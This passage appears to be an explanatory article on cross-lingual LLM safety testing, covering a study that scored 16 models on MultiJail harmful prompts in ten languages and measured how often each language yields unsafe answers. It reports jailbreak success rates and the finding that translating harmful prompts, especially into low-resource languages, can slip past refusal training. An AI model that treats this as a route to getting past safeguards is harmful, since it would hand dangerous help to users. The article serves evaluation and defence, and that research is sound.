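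The researchers, at Stanford University, gave 16 models the 315 MultiJail prompts in each of ten languages: English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The models came from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, and all predate the current generation. Most ran at four settings that varied how random their answers were, making 61 configurations in total. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, producing about 1.9 million answers.

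GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (clear refusal), and the researchers counted grades of 4 and 5 as safe. Two people checked 300 of these verdicts; one agreed with 93 percent of them and the other with 97 percent. They relied on Google Translate for languages other than English, Chinese, Thai and Bengali.

### How item response theory works

Suppose two pupils each score 70 percent on different tests. If one test was much harder, the equal scores hide a difference in ability. Item response theory estimates the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every question together, and places both on one scale. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is

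$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma(\theta-\beta),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\theta$ is the pupil's ability and $\beta$ is the question's difficulty. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A pupil whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. With an ability one unit higher, the chance is 73 percent.

In the safety study, the test-takers are model configurations, the questions are prompts, and a correct answer is a safe one. The researchers added terms for language:

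$$P(\text{safe})=\sigma\big(\alpha\,[(\theta+\delta)-(\beta+\gamma+\tau)]\big)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\theta$ | How safe the model is in general |
| $\delta$ | How much safer this model is in this language than in English (negative if it is less safe) |
| $\beta$ | How hard the prompt is to answer safely in English |
| $\gamma$ | How much harder the language makes every prompt, for every model |
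| $\tau$ | How much harder this prompt is in this language, beyond what the other terms predict |
| $\alpha$ | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

For English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero. The researchers call $\tau$ the cross-lingual safety gap.

If $\alpha=1$ and $\delta=0$, a model with $\theta=0.9$, which is about average, has a $\sigma(2.4)$, or 0.92, chance of giving a safe answer in English to a prompt with $\beta=-1.5$. In a language with $\gamma=0.3$ and no gap for this prompt, the chance is $\sigma(2.1)$, or 0.89. If the prompt has a gap of $\tau=1.5$ in that language, the chance drops to $\sigma(0.6)$, or 0.65. In 1,000 attempts, the gap would raise the number of unsafe answers from about 109 to 354.

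The answers alone can't determine how to divide the difficulty between $\gamma$ and $\tau$. If every prompt is one unit harder in Thai, setting $\gamma$ to 1 and every $\tau$ to 0 gives the same predictions as setting $\gamma$ to 0 and every $\tau$ to 1. The researchers therefore chose 40 "anchor" prompts that seemed to behave similarly across languages and kept $\tau$ close to zero for those. They also assumed that most gaps are small and a few are large.

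The researchers tested the choice of anchors on simulated data. When half of the prompts had gaps, and those gaps were evenly split between making prompts harder and making them easier, only 4 percent of the chosen anchors were unsuitable. When all the gaps made prompts harder, 60 percent were unsuitable, which is worse than choosing at random. A cause that affected many prompts in the same direction could therefore distort the estimates. The results also depend on using English as the baseline. When the researchers used another language instead, an average of only about 55 of the 100 largest gaps stayed on the list.

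### Models that fail most in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe answers most often in English: all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. Earlier studies had led researchers to expect the most unsafe answers in languages with little training text. GPT models often fit that pattern, doing worst in Swahili or Javanese.

Different settings of one model tend to behave alike, so the 22 results are not independent. When the researchers repeated the analysis with one configuration per model, English was the worst language for six of the 16 models. If each language were equally likely to be the worst, English would be the worst for one or two models by chance.

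The reversal is clearest in Grok. Its jailbreak success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that get an unsafe answer, was 22.0 percent in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. For the versions that don't reason before answering, the rates were 35.4 and 18.8 percent. DeepSeek's overall rate was only about 3 percent, so its differences between languages may be small.

A model might look safe in Bengali only because it didn't understand the question. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini sort Grok's answers in four languages into genuine responses and ones that suggested Grok hadn't understood, such as a request to translate the prompt. They then removed the answers that suggested incomprehension and those the provider's system had blocked.

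| Language | Unsafe before correction (%) | Incomprehension (%) | Unsafe after correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0 | 0.6 | 22.3 |
| Javanese | 15.4 | 4.0 | 16.1 |
| Swahili | 14.7 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Bengali | 12.3 | 0.7 | 12.5 |

English stayed at least 6 points above the other three, so a complete failure to understand the prompts can't explain the reversal. The check could still miss partial misunderstanding. A model that recognised a prompt's topic but missed its harmful purpose could give a harmless answer that GPT-4.1-mini would count as genuine.

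Grok may also refuse more often in Bengali whether or not a prompt is harmful. MultiJail can't be used to test this because it labels every prompt harmful, although GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as benign or mostly harmless. Answering the same questions about harmless Bengali prompts would show whether Grok recognises harm better in Bengali or is just less helpful.

The researchers repeated the analysis on about 3,080 prompts from XSafety, which shares four languages with MultiJail. Eight Gemini configurations dropped out because of technical errors, and the other 53 answered each prompt once instead of ten times. Again, 22 configurations did worst in English, but this group included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones. The XSafety results confirm that the reversal isn't peculiar to MultiJail, but they give less support to the idea that particular models are consistently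 weak in English.

Scarce training data can't explain why a model does worst in English, the language with the most text. The researchers suggest that companies may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently, but they don't explain the mechanism. The reversal also counts against the idea that safety training depends on English wording and fails without it, since that would normally make English the safest language.

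### Translation errors and cultural mismatch

The researchers measured translation quality with four automatic tools. For the three with a clear result, the correlation between translation quality and $\tau$ was about −0.10, so better translations had slightly smaller gaps. Squaring that correlation shows that translation quality explained about 1 percent of the variance in $\tau$.

The tools are an imperfect measure, because their ratings agreed only weakly with those of native speakers. But the native speakers' ratings of 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali correlated even more weakly with $\tau$, at −0.01. Nobody rated the Swahili and Javanese translations by hand, although these languages had the highest shares of prompts with large gaps.

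A low correlation across all the prompts can hide large effects on a few. The native speakers rated only 40 of the 945 translations as poor or unintelligible. Six of these were among the 50 largest gaps in the three languages, compared with about two expected by chance. In several cases the translation had lost the criminal meaning, so models had less reason to refuse. Some of the answers that counted as unsafe may have been reasonable replies to the question the model received.

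One such prompt also affects the study's finding about types of harm. Among the 100 largest gaps, the average $\tau$ was 4.02 for theft, 2.70 for weapons and 2.17 for discrimination. The researchers conclude that the largest gaps cluster in physical harms and cite earlier evidence that language models represent physical concepts less consistently across languages than abstract ones.

But seven of the 15 largest gaps come from a single prompt about stealing a car, in seven languages. Its Bengali translation lost the idea of theft. Without those seven entries, the average for theft falls to about 2.1, slightly below that for discrimination. Translation may not explain the whole effect, since the Thai version had one of the largest gaps but wasn't among the severe mistranslations. Weapons and property crime still rank above discrimination, but so does fraud, which isn't a physical harm. On XSafety,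 which sorts prompts differently, the largest average gaps were in unsafe instructions and attempts to divert a model from its task. The evidence for a physical-harm pattern is therefore much weaker than the original average for theft suggests.

To look for cultural causes, native speakers examined 30 prompts with perfect translations and very large gaps. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, often a reference to an American institution such as the FBI. In five of the 12, the translation seemed less threatening, less specific or different in formality. These judgements are the closest the study comes to examining how wording works in each language. The other 18 prompts had no obvious cultural problem, so their gaps remain unexplained.

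### Scarce training data

Javanese and Swahili had the strongest signs of trouble. Among prompts outside the anchor set, 44 percent in Javanese and 34 percent in Swahili had gaps larger than the language's overall effect, compared with 17 to 27 percent in the other seven languages. Models also gave less consistent answers in languages with little training text, refusing a prompt on one attempt and complying on the next. This supports scarce data as a partial explanation, but languages with little text also tend to have fewer good translators and less safety training.

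Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, offer a way to reduce the influence of translation and culture. They machine-translated English prompts that a chatbot shouldn't answer into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected each translation, then wrote a second version that fitted local culture and ordinary speech. If poor translation or foreign references caused most of the failures, models should handle the localised versions noticeably better.

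Instead of grading answers, the researchers examined the models' internal activity. Much as Fein and colleagues did for hedging, they subtracted averages to find a direction, $\mathbf{r}_{\mathrm{en}}$, that separates harmful from safe English prompts and that earlier research had linked to refusal. They calculated a similar difference, $\mathbf{r}_{\ell}$, for each African language and measured how much of the English signal it kept:

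$$\text{retained}=\frac{\mathbf{r}_{\mathrm{en}}^{\top}\mathbf{r}_{\ell}}{\mathbf{r}_{\mathrm{en}}^{\top}\mathbf{r}_{\mathrm{en}}}\times 100$$

A score of 100 percent means harmful prompts in the other language move the model as far along this direction as English ones do. A score of 0 means they don't move it at all, and a negative score means they move it the opposite way. The table gives the percentage retained in a middle layer of each of three models.

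| Language | Mistral: literal | Mistral: localised | Llama: literal | Llama: localised | Qwen2.5: literal | Qwen2.5: localised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1 | 1.9 | −7.4 | −7.6 | −1.2 | 0.5 |
| Hausa | −0.6 | −2.9 | −1.6 | −3.7 | 1.0 | −2.2 |
| Swahili | −7.4 | −7.7 | 27.3 | 27.7 | −1.1 | −2.3 |
| Twi | 3.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 6.6 |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10 percent. Localisation changed the scores by no more than about 3 points and usually lowered them slightly. The average probability of a standard refusal across all the models tested was also nearly the same, at 1.05 percent for literal prompts and 1.15 percent for localised ones. So mistranslation and unfamiliar references don't seem to be the main problem in these languages.

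That points towards a lack of training in the languages, but the comparison has important gaps. The models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and their developers hadn't given them safety training in African languages. Oppong and colleagues found no suitable comparison language at that size, so it is hard to tell how much signal a translation into a better-served language would lose. They also warn that poorly split Amharic words probably distorted the measurements, and that garbled output may have lowered the refusal figures. Their evidence is correlational, because they didn't alter the models' internal activity to see whether refusals returned.

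*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* found that models' internal activity usually distinguished harmful from harmless prompts even in languages where the models rarely refused, so the low scores don't mean that the models failed to detect harm. Models could make this distinction and still not refuse if they separate harmful prompts in Hausa along a different direction from the one that triggers refusal in English.

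### Could grammar explain the gaps?

If evidentials caused safety failures, those failures should be more common in languages with evidentials than in similar languages without them. MultiJail hardly allows that comparison. According to de Haan, English has no grammatical evidentials, and neither do the Romance languages other than French, so Italian has none. His WALS entries *Datapoint Mandarin*, *Datapoint Vietnamese* and *Datapoint Swahili* record none either. CALS, a website that copies WALS records, also lists none in *Features for Thai*. Its *Features for Korean* lists indirect evidentials, marked by a verbal affix or clitic.

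The status of the other three languages is less certain. De Haan doesn't discuss Arabic or Javanese, and he says that Indo-Aryan languages, which include Bengali, generally lack evidentials. Yet Bhadra (2017), in *Evidentiality and Questions*, analyses how evidentials behave in Bengali questions and assertions. Aikhenvald and LaPolla (2007), in *New perspectives on evidentials*, warn against relying on generalisations from de Haan's survey because they consider its coverage of the forms inadequate.

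Korean is therefore the only one of the ten clearly recorded as having grammatical evidentials. Its gaps were fairly large, averaging 0.78 regardless of whether they made prompts harder or easier. Only Javanese had a higher average (0.89), and the other seven languages averaged between 0.54 and 0.65. But Korean's share of prompts with large positive gaps was unremarkable, and it differs from the other languages in many ways besides evidentials, so its results alone can't show which feature matters.

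Severe failures don't require evidentials. Swahili has none, yet it had the second-highest share of large gaps in MultiJail. De Haan found evidentials in only three African languages in his sample (Afrikaans, Lega and Beja), so they probably don't explain the weak signals that Oppong and colleagues measured in Twi, Hausa and Amharic.

Most of the prompts, like Vajjala's examples, are questions or requests. This makes them a poor test because, as De Haan notes, evidentials tend to occur in statements about real events, especially past ones. Evidentials can also appear in questions. De Haan quotes a sentence in Barasano, a language of Colombia, that means "Is he a toucan?" and has an evidential on the verb. San Roque, Floyd and Norcliffe (2017), in *Evidentiality and interrogativity*, describe how this use varies between languages. But a request for instructions usually contains nothing for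 a Korean evidential to mark.

Even with better prompts, the statistical model could not isolate the effect of evidence marking, because it has no term for it. If an ending made every Korean prompt harder for every language model, the effect would be included in $\gamma$, along with the effects of scarce data and everything else about Korean. If it affected only some language models, it would be included in $\delta$, and if it affected only some prompts, in $\tau$. A large $\tau$ can locate a problem without identifying its cause. Language and type of harm together explained only 8.2 percent of the variance in $\tau$.

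An experiment that changes only the evidential, like the one outlined earlier for guard models, would add one term to the difficulty:

$$\beta+\gamma+\tau+\eta e$$

where $e$ is 1 for the version with the evidential and 0 for the version without it. Because both versions share the same $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$, any consistent difference between them would appear in $\eta$. Scarce data and cultural references would affect both versions equally.

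### Model failure or classifier failure?

The Stanford researchers graded chatbots' answers, not the verdicts of a guard model. A commercial chatbot may have both kinds of protection. If the model gives a safe answer with probability $m$, and a classifier catches an unsafe answer with probability $c$, the chance that an unsafe answer reaches the user is

$$P(\text{unsafe answer delivered})=(1-m)(1-c)$$

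Suppose that in English the model responds safely to 90 percent of harmful prompts, and the classifier catches 90 percent of the unsafe answers. Only 1 percent of harmful prompts then produce an unsafe answer that reaches the user. In another language, the figure is 5 percent. Either success rate could have fallen to 50 percent while the other stayed at 90. A drop in the model's rate calls for more safety training and a drop in the classifier's calls for a better classifier, but a test of the finished product can't show which rate fell.

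The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026) makes the same distinction. The Forum is an industry body for developers of advanced AI, and its brief covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and cyberattacks. The Forum says it is unclear whether failures outside English come from the model, the classifiers around it, or both, and recommends testing the model and the deployed product separately. It cites the Stanford study as evidence that safety can degrade outside English, but that study can't show which part is at fault.

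The provider's system blocked some of Grok's answers in the incomprehension check, from 0.2 percent in Swahili to 0.8 percent in Bengali. A separate filter may have been responsible, but the published results show no other sign of one, and the blocked answers are too few to explain the reversal.

The study did use one classifier in all ten languages, the grader GPT-5.2. As a check, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 9,450 of the same answers. Agreement among the three graders, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was highest in Korean at 0.80, compared with 0.78 in English and 0.66 in Javanese. Korean endings evidently did not make the graders disagree. However, all three could have made the same mistakes, and instructions and refusals contain little hearsay.

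A Frontier Model Forum brief describes a different result, from a test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute that translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Automatic graders differed most from human experts in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has evidentials, and de Haan reports them in the Dravidian family, to which Telugu belongs. The brief doesn't give a cause for the disagreements, and these two languages also differ from the others in script and training data.
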